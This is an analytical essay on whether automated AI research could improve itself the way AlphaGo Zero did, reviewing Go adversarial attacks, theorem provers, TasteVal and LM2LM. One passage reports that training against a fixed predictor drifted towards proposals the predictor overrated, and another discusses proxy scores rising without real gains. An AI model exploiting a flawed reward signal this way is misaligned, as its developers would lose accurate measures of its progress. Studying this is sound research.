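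Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest one, starting a small share of self-play games from positions where the trick was under way. The updated networks defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers, and one won 56% of games against the May 2024 network by forming a bigger ring, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Another used an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games against an earlier network at 512 simulations per move, after training with 6% of KataGo's compute.

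For the second repair, the team alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations. This procedure is itself a loop in which each round learns from the last, and it made steady progress against known attacks without removing the weakness that allowed them. For the third repair, the team built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, but the program lost to the same kind of attack.

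Given that result, the type of network is unlikely to be the cause, and self-play remains a likely one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and style of play has little incentive to explore, and may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails badly for groups that form a ring. KataGo's rating rose for years while this weakness remained. A research system that measured its progress against its own earlier versions could have the same problem.

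### Formal proofs

Formal theorem proving is a step closer to research than board games are. Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu et al., 2022) applied expert iteration to Lean with a 774-million-parameter language model. Given what remains to be proved, the model generates possible next steps, and a search combines them into complete proofs. The model is then trained on its own earlier attempts. As in Go, the program can try things out with little compute and get an exact result.

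A theorem prover differs from a game-playing program mainly in having no opponent to keep its tasks at the right difficulty. If its list of problems is fixed, it has little left to learn from those it can already prove, and a failed search leaves no proof to imitate. The loop therefore stalls unless something keeps supplying problems slightly harder than those it can already prove.

DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in a *Nature* paper by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, dealt with this by generating problems in bulk. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about one million problems from prose into Lean, producing about 80 million formal statements. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the prover that trained on them as AlphaZero-style. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof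 also generates variants and trains on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three problems, including the hardest.

Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. A mistranslated problem may still be a good training exercise, so translation errors matter less in training than when someone wants the answer to the original question.

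Exact checking also takes time, and *Lean-STaR* (2024) warns that Lean's slowness could become a bottleneck for expert iteration. The paper also shows that the loop is only one source of progress. Expert iteration alone solved 43.0% of the problems on a competition mathematics benchmark, while a version in which the model also wrote out its reasoning before each step solved 45.4%. As with KataGo, the extra gain came from a change that people devised.

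By April 2026 the best provers had reached the maximum score on some standard tests. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a very hard exam for North American undergraduates. A third, Aristotle, had reached the gold-medal standard of the 2025 Olympiad with a trained proof-search model, Monte Carlo tree search and informal reasoning. These systems differ considerably, and some use general-purpose language models as agents, so their scores don't isolate the effect of expert iteration. A perfect score also doesn't show how much further a prover could improve.

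Results on research problems are more informative. AxiomProver and Aristotle have each written Lean proofs for previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AxiomProver has proved Fel's conjecture, an open question in algebra. Other projects needed more human help. Numina-Lean-Agent worked with two experts to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, and one mathematician spent ten days guiding a system through a result in mathematical physics. In all cases, people had already decided which statement was worth proving.

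## The argument that automated research could run the same loop

In Go, people wrote the training procedure and made nearly all the later improvements to it. The argument is that a machine could also do this work and get better at it through a loop like the one that trained the Go player. The argument has five premises, and the last follows from the others if each round of research resembles the one before.

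1. A researcher chooses experiments by a judgement that a machine can learn.
2. The results of the experiments improve that judgement.
3. Better judgement yields more insight per unit of experimental compute.
4. The insight improves the researcher or its tools.
5. The next round of research therefore starts from a better place.

Different writers defend different parts of this argument. Some describe the loop without mentioning experiments. Others argue that better judgement would save experiments but say little about how a machine would acquire it. Even if all five premises hold, they imply only that savings carry over from one round to the next, and each round could still save fewer experiments than the last.

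### What the games support

The evidence from games supports the third premise most strongly. In both sets of Hex experiments, training the network greatly reduced the search needed to play at a given strength.

Games also support the first premise, at least where a system can practise on a huge number of examples. AlphaZero's network learned to suggest good moves without searching ahead in three games. Judgement about research may be harder to learn. Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. The best model was right on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and experienced researchers score an estimated 77%. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would teach them more.

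For the second premise, the games show that results can improve judgement, but not how many results it takes. Plaat describes AlphaGo Zero as a system that uses search to improve its own training input. Similarly, a researcher with better judgement would run more informative experiments and so have better results to learn from. But AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games, and no laboratory can run millions of training experiments. The argument works only if the machine can learn from far fewer results, or if it starts with much of the necessary judgement from reading about other people's experiments.

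Games provide the least evidence about the fourth premise, because in a game it holds automatically. AlphaGo Zero trained on its own games, so whatever it learned about good moves made it a better player. But a researcher who discovers a better way to filter training data does not automatically get better at choosing experiments. The discovery has to help indirectly, by producing a more capable model to do the next round of research or by reducing the resources later experiments need.

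*Self-Improving AI* (2025) points out that self-improvement in AI has historically meant training a model's weights while people kept the architecture, objective, update rule and code mostly fixed. AlphaGo Zero fits this description, except that it also generated its own training data. An automated researcher would have to improve the parts that AlphaGo Zero's designers fixed in advance.

The fifth premise held in games, although the gains shrank. Later Hex networks beat earlier searches, so each round began from a stronger starting point. But every round used the same game, whereas a researcher who solves one problem moves on to another.

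### Matching the parts

The table pairs each part of the Go program with its nearest counterpart in research. It treats experimental runs as moves, following *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research*.

| In Go | In research | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The current method, the results so far and the open hypotheses | The board shows everything that matters to the game, while a research record leaves out much that affects the next result |
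| Move | The next experiment | The rules list every legal move, but a researcher has to invent the candidates |
| Policy | The habit of choosing some experiments over others | A habit learned on one kind of problem may not suit another |
| Value estimate | A prediction of how much a line of work will achieve | A Go program predicts only who will win, while a researcher also has to predict how much a result will teach |
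| Search | Thinking through possible experiments, then running some | Looking ahead in Go applies the exact rules, while thinking about an experiment gives only a prediction |
| Final result | The measured outcome of a project, such as lower error for the same training compute | Every game has a definite result, but a project may end without one |
| Distillation | Training the researcher on its results and its best reasoning, so that it makes good choices quickly | Some lessons may end up in notes or code instead of in the model |
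| One simulated game | One experiment | A simulated game is cheap and exact, while an experiment is costly and noisy |

The match is loosest for search. A Go program makes a move to win, but it runs a simulation to find out which move to make. An experiment is more like a simulation than a move, since its main purpose is to inform a later decision. Treating experiments as simulations also fits the claim about compute better, because a laboratory wants to reach a good decision with fewer experiments, just as a trained Go network reaches one with fewer simulations.

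Under either mapping, research needs two steps where a Go program needs one. A Go program can work out what follows from a move using only the rules. A researcher can predict the probable effects of a change to the training method but has to run an experiment to learn the actual effects. One version of the loop improves these predictions, and another improves the choice of which experiments to run.

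### A model trained on its own best reasoning

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the first version of this argument in October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. In his general scheme, calling a weak policy many times gives a better decision than calling it once, a step he names amplification. Training then teaches the policy to predict the better decision directly, and the improved policy makes the next amplification more powerful. In AlphaGo Zero, the network is the weak policy and tree search is the amplification. He suggests that outside Go, a question-answering system might break a question into pieces and answer each separately, or a model might think for longer.

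Christiano was interested in safety. It is hard to write a reward function that captures what people care about, and AlphaGo Zero seemed to offer an alternative. Its training converges towards a fixed point, a policy that the search can no longer improve. If thinking longer made a model more capable without changing what it was trying to do, repeating the process might produce a very capable system that still did what people wanted. He thought researchers could already look for such a method, but he did not claim to have one, and he ruled out tree search aimed at a simple goal in the real world. He made no claim in the post about experiments or the compute they use.

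One commenter on the post points out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so the program always receives some information that doesn't come from its own evaluations. A model that answers questions by breaking them into smaller ones and answering those has no such signal. Another commenter agrees that AlphaGo Zero is in this sense better grounded, and more likely to be stable, than amplification in general.

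The philosopher Toby Ord applied the comparison to language models in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His example starts with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without first reasoning at length, and amplifies it by letting it reason at length, as OpenAI's o1 does. A new model then learns to give the amplified model's final answers without the intermediate steps, and the cycle repeats with the new model. Ord notes that mathematics and programming are especially good sources of training data because a computer can check the solutions. In less clear-cut areas, a developer might use the extra compute to generate many drafts, edit them and keep only the best.

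Ord calls this a plausible pathway to much more powerful systems, but also says it is "not at all clear whether this would work". Progress might level off quickly. Each new model might need many more parameters to absorb the reasoning of the last, a problem AlphaGo Zero's network may already have had. There might also be too many steps, each step might take too long, or engineers might need years to overcome the obstacles.

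Part of Ord's proposal is probably now ordinary practice. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider it plausible that models that reason at length are already helping create better training data for their successors.

Ord's loop could improve a model's reasoning without reducing the number of experiments needed. A model that thinks for longer about an untested training method can work out what existing knowledge implies, and distillation lets it reach those conclusions faster, but neither step shows what the method will actually do. *You can't skip exploration* argues that even the world's best and fastest reasoner would have to experiment to learn facts that nobody yet knows, although good reasoning would help it choose the experiments. The essay makes a partial exception for experiments run in a perfect simulation. Go programs have such a simulation because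 the rules of the game are known, but AI researchers mostly don't. A loop that improves reasoning can therefore make up for fewer experiments only to the extent that existing results contain the answer.

### A researcher that learns which experiments to run

The claim about saving compute depends on the second version of the loop, in which the researcher learns from each experiment how to choose the next. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online comment, comes closest to making the full case. It estimates that the very best human researchers learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile, although the two groups have similar brains, genes and amounts of experience. It argues that if such small differences matter so much, human research taste is probably far from any limit, and machines that differ from people much more could have far better taste. It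 then considers what would happen if each doubling of taste took less time than the last.

The tenfold difference is an impression rather than a measurement. Star researchers may also owe some of their success to luck or better problems, as well as to learning more from each experiment. If the estimate is right, there is room for better judgement, but it doesn't follow that a research loop would produce it, because the gap between two researchers isn't evidence of how either acquired their taste.

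A reply to the comment suggests how a machine might acquire research taste. Developers could train a model to predict the results of experiments and use its predictions to choose which to run. The model could practise on tens of thousands of experiments, which a person could hardly do, and each result would show fairly clearly whether its prediction was right. This is the most concrete proposal for the first two premises, though the reply warns that training for very good taste might be somewhat tricky and takes no strong view on how much the mechanism would add.

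*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, also gives taste a central role. It expects better research taste to be the main driver if AI systems begin to improve faster and faster without more hardware. It defines research taste more broadly than experimental taste, to include choosing which directions to pursue. The model links improvements in taste to general AI progress and does not separate out what a researcher learns from its own runs, so it relies more on the fourth premise than on the second. Only some of its parameters are based on data, and its creators call the rest intuitive guesses.

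Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, list ways in which plentiful machine labour could get more out of each experiment. Machines could find bugs and design flaws before a run starts, monitor it constantly, and stop it as soon as the important results are in. These measures would save compute even if the machines learned nothing from the results. Others on the list, such as concentrating on the most promising research and combining each result with all the earlier evidence, depend on judgement. Getting more out of each experiment is one of several possible answers to a shortage of compute, and Eth and Davidson add that working around the shortage could itself slow progress. The simple model they use to introduce their feedback loop also leaves out better judgement. In that model, each machine researcher writes papers at a constant rate,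 and progress only lets the same chips run more researchers.

Tom Davidson returned to the compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives seven replies to those who expect it to block rapid progress, roughly in ascending order of importance, and mentions designing better experiments only in the last two. In one, he argues that unlimited machine talent could speed up research more than estimates from manufacturing suggest, partly because it could design better experiments. In the other, he argues that AI could improve by several routes, including better experiments, and that it would be enough for one of them to avoid the bottleneck. He doesn't explain in either reply how a machine would learn to design such experiments.

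Davidson also replies that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on its existing chips. That supports the fourth premise, since research improves the researcher's tools, but a researcher who chose experiments at random would benefit just as much. He also argues that economic estimates leave out the effect of smarter workers. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. The median answer was six times, but top employees are probably also better at coding and much else, so the figure doesn't isolate taste.

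Davidson presents all this as a rough research note. He estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosive software-driven advance despite the compute bottleneck. Such an advance would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The estimate covers every route he considers, so it is not the probability that the research loop described here would work.

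### Choosing three changes out of ten

Suppose an agent has ten proposed changes to a training method and enough compute to test three. Five changes concern the training data, and five concern the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. Each change in one group has a 40% chance of helping, and each change in the other has a 10% chance. The agent doesn't know which group is which, so it gives every change a 25% chance and expects to find one helpful change for every four runs. An agent that knew the data changes were better would test only those and need an average of 2.5 runs per helpful change, so better ranking alone would give a compute multiplier of 1.6.

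The first agent can learn some of this from its own results. It tests two data changes and one optimiser change, and only the first data change helps. The probability of these results is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.216 if the data changes are the better group, and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054 if the optimiser changes are. The first figure is four times the second, so the agent should now be 80% confident that the data changes are the better group. If the next ten proposals fall into the same two groups, a new data change has a 34% chance of helping (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a new optimiser change has a 16% chance.

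| What the agent believes | Chance that a tested change helps | Helpful changes expected from three runs | Runs per helpful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the groups | 25% | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 80% confident that data changes are better | 34% | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| Certain, and right, that data changes are better | 40% | 1.20 | 2.5 |

Because of what it learned from three runs, the agent will need about a quarter fewer runs from now on. It would have learned less if all three changes had failed. It would then have been only 60% confident that the optimiser changes were better, and would have expected 0.84 helpful changes from the next three runs.

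The calculation assumes the agent already knows that data changes and optimiser changes succeed at different rates. A real agent would have to discover this key fact. From its three results, it might equally conclude that simple changes work better than complicated ones, or that changes from a particular paper work better than others. To tell which explanation is right, it would need more runs or knowledge from elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the next ten proposals resemble the first ten. If they all concern the design of the network, what the agent has learned about data and optimisers may not help it rank them.

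The agent has no results for the seven changes it didn't test, whereas a tree search provides some information about many of the moves it rejects. If the agent's ranking puts a whole group of good changes near the bottom, it may never find out. It can guard against this by using one of its next three runs to test an optimiser change. On average, this yields 0.18 fewer helpful changes, the difference between 34% and 16%, but it checks the agent's belief. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a similar problem in games, where searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's first preference may produce many positions but little new information about which moves are good.

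Better ranking can reduce the runs needed per helpful change only to 2.5, which the agent reaches once it is certain which group is better. To reduce them further, it has to find a second pattern, such as which kinds of data change work. It can use the saved runs for some of that search, but nothing in the example makes the second pattern easier to find than the first.

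## Whether automated researchers learn to choose better experiments

In the example of the ten proposals, better ranking saved runs, and the results of the runs improved the ranking. Recent experiments test these two effects, mostly separately. TasteVal measures how much compute good judgement saves. Other projects test whether a model's judgement improves when it learns from experimental results.

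### How TasteVal separates judgement from coding

Most tests of AI research ability let one agent choose the experiments and write the code, so a poor result may only mean the code had bugs. Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments in words and interprets the results, but can't run code. The Coder, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, implements each experiment, runs it and reports what happened. One monitoring model rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports from the Coder that contain advice.

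The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models from scratch and adapting existing ones. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no developer can train on the solutions, but they published a similar task that they did not use. In that task, the Researcher must pick 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection and is scored on how well it predicts good text in all nine. The Researcher might filter out menus and spam, or decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, which has only 12 million tokens.

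Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor, and ends after 120 hours even if some of that computing time is unused. Time the Researcher spends thinking while the chip is idle does not count towards the 40 hours. After each experiment, the Researcher receives a score on one set of data, but the final result depends on a second set that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts directed the same Coder within the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so matching it is harder than matching a typical expert.

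The compute multiplier is the expert's compute divided by the model's compute for the same score. It is measured at the lower of the two attempts' final scores, so a model that overtakes the expert gets no credit for how far it exceeds the expert's result. If the model takes 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average over six attempts per task and then over the tasks. Models far from expert level have to be compared with experts indirectly, through models that perform at levels in between.

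Separating the two roles does not seem to have handicapped Opus 4.8, even though the Researcher never sees the code. Its multiplier was 0.84 when it worked through the Coder and 0.80 when it did the whole job alone.

### The two trends

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of their results. The final score is 0 for a simple starting solution and 1 for the best expert. Opus and Fable are Anthropic's models, and the others are OpenAI's.

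| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
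| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5's interval lies entirely above the experts' level. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which eight tasks the test contains. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's value.

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant change in pace.

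The trends can differ because progress slows within an attempt. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score, so that the expert has 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes on 1.1. A model with a multiplier of 4 reaches 1.0 after 10 hours and finishes on 1.2. Doubling the multiplier therefore raises the final score by only 9%.

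The same effect may explain part of the sudden acceleration. Between o1 and GPT-5, the final score rose by 0.31, and the multipliers imply that the time experts needed to match the model rose from about 3 hours to 5. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8, the score again rose by 0.31, but the experts' time rose from about 11 hours to 34. The same gain in score raised the multiplier 1.7-fold the first time and threefold the second, apparently because the experts improved quickly at first and slowly later. These conversions are rough because they average over very different tasks. But they suggest that steady progress in scores could look like accelerating progress in compute savings as models approach and pass the experts' best results.

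The compute multiplier is still the right measure of whether judgement saves experiments. Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half their compute. A laboratory that wants to beat the best existing results would care more about the final score, where Opus 5.5 was only 14% ahead with the full budget.

The models also remain worse than experts at distinguishing real improvements from random variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

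TasteVal's tasks are better suited to automation than much of the work in a leading laboratory, because they run on a single chip and provide a quick, reliable score. Hiding that score roughly halved the multipliers of the two models tested without it.

### Thinking longer, predicting results and inventing methods

If thinking can replace experiments, a model that thinks more should have a higher multiplier. In Jaffe and Sherburn's standard setup, Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at a medium one and 1.29 at the highest. They then made it keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output or the experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions, set conditions for abandoning a run and search the literature more widely. On the six tasks used for this comparison, its multiplier was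 1.38 times as high as at the highest ordinary setting, and it cost 53% more to run. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have saved any compute.

In Christiano's terms, this is amplification without distillation, since nobody then trained the model on the decisions it reached.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly, using 1,173 experiments from four tasks. A model received the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt, and predicted the new score. They measured its error relative to the typical change from one score to the next. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical experiments give slightly different results. They estimated this minimum by running 24 experiments nine times each.

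The best models have closed about half the gap between these two figures. Their errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year, and at that rate future models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030 (October 2029 to December 2031). This is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months, so better forecasts of exact scores are unlikely to be the main source of the recent savings. However, a model can rank experiments well without predicting their scores precisely.

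The successful experiments were rarely very original. Fable 5.0 searched the web for earlier work and sorted 540 final submissions by 18 models into four classes: tuning a known recipe, combining published components, modifying a component and inventing a new one. None of the 540 contained a new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient attempts. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined components, 8% modified one and none introduced a new one, so the result doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. A forty-hour task with a clear score may simply reward combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend could slow if further progress depends on new ideas.

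### Where the models' taste came from

TasteVal supports the premise that better judgement yields more insight per unit of compute. It does not test the premise that a researcher's own results improve its judgement, because it compares successive models that laboratories trained. Opus 5.5 did not become more efficient than GPT-4 by running a research loop on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that experimental taste may have improved as a by-product of general capability, without laboratories training for it directly.

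Models learn from results during an attempt. Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the 30th hour in 43% of attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5. But this learning stays in the model's notes and working context, so the next attempt begins without it. To test the expert iteration loop, an experimenter has to give one model the results of experiments and measure whether its later choices improve.

### Learning from executed ideas

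Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system for this kind of test. Its executor turns an idea written in ordinary language into a finished experiment. It asks a language model for ten versions of the code change, keeps the first that fits the existing program, finds available chips, runs the experiment and returns the score. The system works on two problems, each of which starts from a working baseline. The pre-training problem is to train a language model with 124 million parameters to predict text better within 25 minutes. The post-training problem is to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, so that it makes a 1.5-billion-parameter model better at mathematics.

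They first tried evolutionary search, which changes the prompt but not the model's weights. The model proposes 50 or 80 ideas in each round, and the executor tests them all. In the next round, the model develops variations on ideas that beat the baseline and also proposes ideas meant to differ from the earlier ones. Variations make up half of the new ideas at first, and their share grows in later rounds.

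Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the pre-training problem, it cut the time needed to reach a fixed level of error from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far above the human record of 2.1 minutes.

When GPT-5 proposed the same number of ideas without seeing any results, its best idea was clearly worse than the best from the search, so the gains did not come only from trying many ideas. This is evidence that seeing results improves later choices, at least on the same problem. Of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions as the search continued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the 69.4% solution in round two and then stalled, and GPT-5 also levelled off early.

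Si and colleagues then tried to build the lessons into a model's weights, which is closer to what AlphaGo Zero does. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The reward for each idea was its measured result, or zero if the experiment failed to run. On the mathematics problem, the average accuracy of the model's ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. The accuracy of the best idea in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

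The model had settled on simple ideas. At the start of training on the pre-training problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round were one of two easy changes, replacing one standard layer with another or averaging saved copies of a model. By the end, 119 were. Its reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to fail in the executor.

Rewarding the average result encourages safe ideas. Suppose a safe idea always runs and reaches 50% accuracy, while a bold one runs one time in three and then reaches 65%. If failed runs score zero, the bold idea averages only 22%, so training favours the safe one. But a researcher can discard failures and keep the best result, so it would be better to try the bold idea several times. A Go program can't take back a bad move in a real game, so reliability matters more there.

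Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts. None brought clear gains in the first rounds, and the researchers stopped the trials early. They also trained the model on one problem at a time, so even the higher average doesn't show that it learned to choose experiments in general. The training also used a lot of compute. The pre-training run involved about 8,700 experiments, each on eight chips for up to 25 minutes, or up to 29,000 chip-hours in total.

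### Citations and past experiments as training signals

A training signal that needs no new experiments would avoid most of this expense. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the signal in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to judge from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. The best of these judge models was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training, and did about as well on papers published after the period its training covered. They then used it to train a second model to propose research ideas, rewarding each idea according to how many of the second model's other ideas it beat in the judge's comparisons.

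Citations reflect what other scientists found useful, including a paper's choice of problem, which TasteVal leaves out. But a paper may be cited because its topic is fashionable, and citation counts don't measure how much its authors learned per hour of computing. A model trained on citations could learn which ideas people will like without learning which experiments will work.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models trained with reinforcement learning to predict which of two ideas will do better on a given benchmark. This training signal is closer to an experimental result. A researcher could use the models to shortlist ideas before testing any of them.

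Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave language models the records of past experiments and asked them to predict how much new changes would help. They did not train any models. Their collection holds 2,653 experiments from nine settings, which took about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. They scored how well the predicted ranking agreed with the real one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Records from the same setting raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records only from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

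Adding results helped far more than adding reasoning. In one setting, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from its lowest to its highest level increased the agreement from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. This supports the view that a researcher can't replace experiments with harder thinking, since the missing information was in the results.

Better predictions also led to better choices. In a simulated project of eight rounds, each method chose 24 experiments from a changing list of candidates. The best improvement found was 15.8% larger with records from the same setting than without any records, and 11.6% larger with records from other settings. Each set of 244 records had required 244 runs, about ten times as many as the project itself. A laboratory would be unlikely to run that many experiments just to improve 24 choices, but one that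 already had the records could reuse them in many projects.

Past results can also mislead. In one setting, the standard recipe already used an optimiser called Muon. A simple statistical method that looks for the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would help there, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant made the model clearly worse. Opus 5 had predicted almost exactly that loss from the description alone.

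### Training a model to propose better experiments

An overlapping team came closest to closing the loop. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to the training of small language models. Testing every proposal would have taken too much compute. They estimate that a typical training run of this kind involves 25,600 proposals and that each would take 45 hours to test on Nvidia's B200 chips, or more than a million hours in total.

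Their method, LM2LM, therefore uses predicted results for most of the rewards. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reads the records of 100 real experiments and predicts how much each proposal would help. Reinforcement learning then makes proposals with high predicted gains more likely. At three points during training, the team runs some of the highest-rated proposals and adds the real results to the records GPT-6 Sol reads. In total, the process uses 200 real experiments.

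The team tested the trained model by running its proposals on tasks it had not seen in training. The table shows the results for models that generate text one token at a time. The gains are reductions in prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, and a negative number means the proposals increased the error.

| Proposing model | Average gain of four proposals | Gain of the best of four |
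|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 23.4 |

With LM2LM, the best proposal improved along with the average, unlike in Si and colleagues' experiment. LM2LM's reward included a bonus for unusual directions and a penalty for repeats, and training covered 40 tasks instead of one. Any of these differences might have prevented the collapse onto simple ideas. The LM2LM result is also for the best of four proposals, while Si and colleagues measured the best of 128. The best of four depends much more on the average, so LM2LM may not have made exceptional ideas more likely.

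The real experiments were essential. Lin and colleagues repeated the training with a predictor that used only its first 100 records throughout. Early in training, this fixed predictor ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. By the end it ranked only 37% correctly, worse than guessing, because training had favoured proposals whose value it overestimated. With new experiments, the predictor still ranked 61% correctly at the end. In one case, the fixed predictor expected a change of optimiser to help a group of models when it did harm, and the share of proposals for that group that used the change rose from 30% to 79%. In the version with new experiments, a real test exposed the error and the share fell to 8%.

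In AlphaGo Zero, game results provide this correction. LM2LM needs far fewer real results than AlphaGo Zero needs games, partly because it starts from models with extensive knowledge of training methods. GPT-6 Sol's predictions also transferred some of that stronger model's knowledge to the smaller one, though the smaller model proposed better changes than GPT-6 Sol after training.

LM2LM provides good evidence that a model can learn from experimental results to propose better experiments, even for new tasks. It tests individual proposals, not whole research projects, and it does not test the fourth premise. The proposals improved small models trained from scratch, not Qwen3.8-27B or GPT-6 Sol, so no discovery made the researcher more capable.

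The gains appear to have slowed during training, based on a rough calculation from the published figures. The average gain rose from −7.9 to 10.9 in the first 40 steps, which used 131 real experiments, and from 10.9 to 17.1 in the next 56, which used another 69. Each experiment therefore brought about 0.14 units of improvement in the first stage and 0.09 in the second. Some of the early rise may have come from learning to avoid harmful changes, which made up 70% of the untrained model's proposals and 39% of the trained model's.

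## The objection that research has no fixed objective

LM2LM trained a model to propose changes that reduce prediction error, a goal that Lin and colleagues set in advance. Human researchers, unlike the model, have to judge whether their goal is worthwhile, and this difference is the basis of a serious objection to the comparison with Go.

According to this objection, improvements can't build on each other if their target is missing, badly measured or moving. In Go, winning means the same thing in the last round of training as in the first, so every search corrects the policy towards the same target and the corrections accumulate. A researcher has to choose a target first. Even then, she can rarely measure what she cares about, such as how useful a model will be, so she relies on a proxy score, a number she can measure instead.

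These are separate problems, and they damage the loop in different ways.

Without a score for the value of each research direction, a system that proposes directions has no training signal. It can generate any number of them, but it has no basis for repeating some choices rather than others.

If the score can rise without bringing the goal closer, the loop keeps running but reinforces the wrong changes. This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose 20 versions of a training method are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The highest score will be, on average, almost 1.9 standard deviations above the true level. A researcher who credits that version's design will draw a false conclusion and base her next experiments on it.

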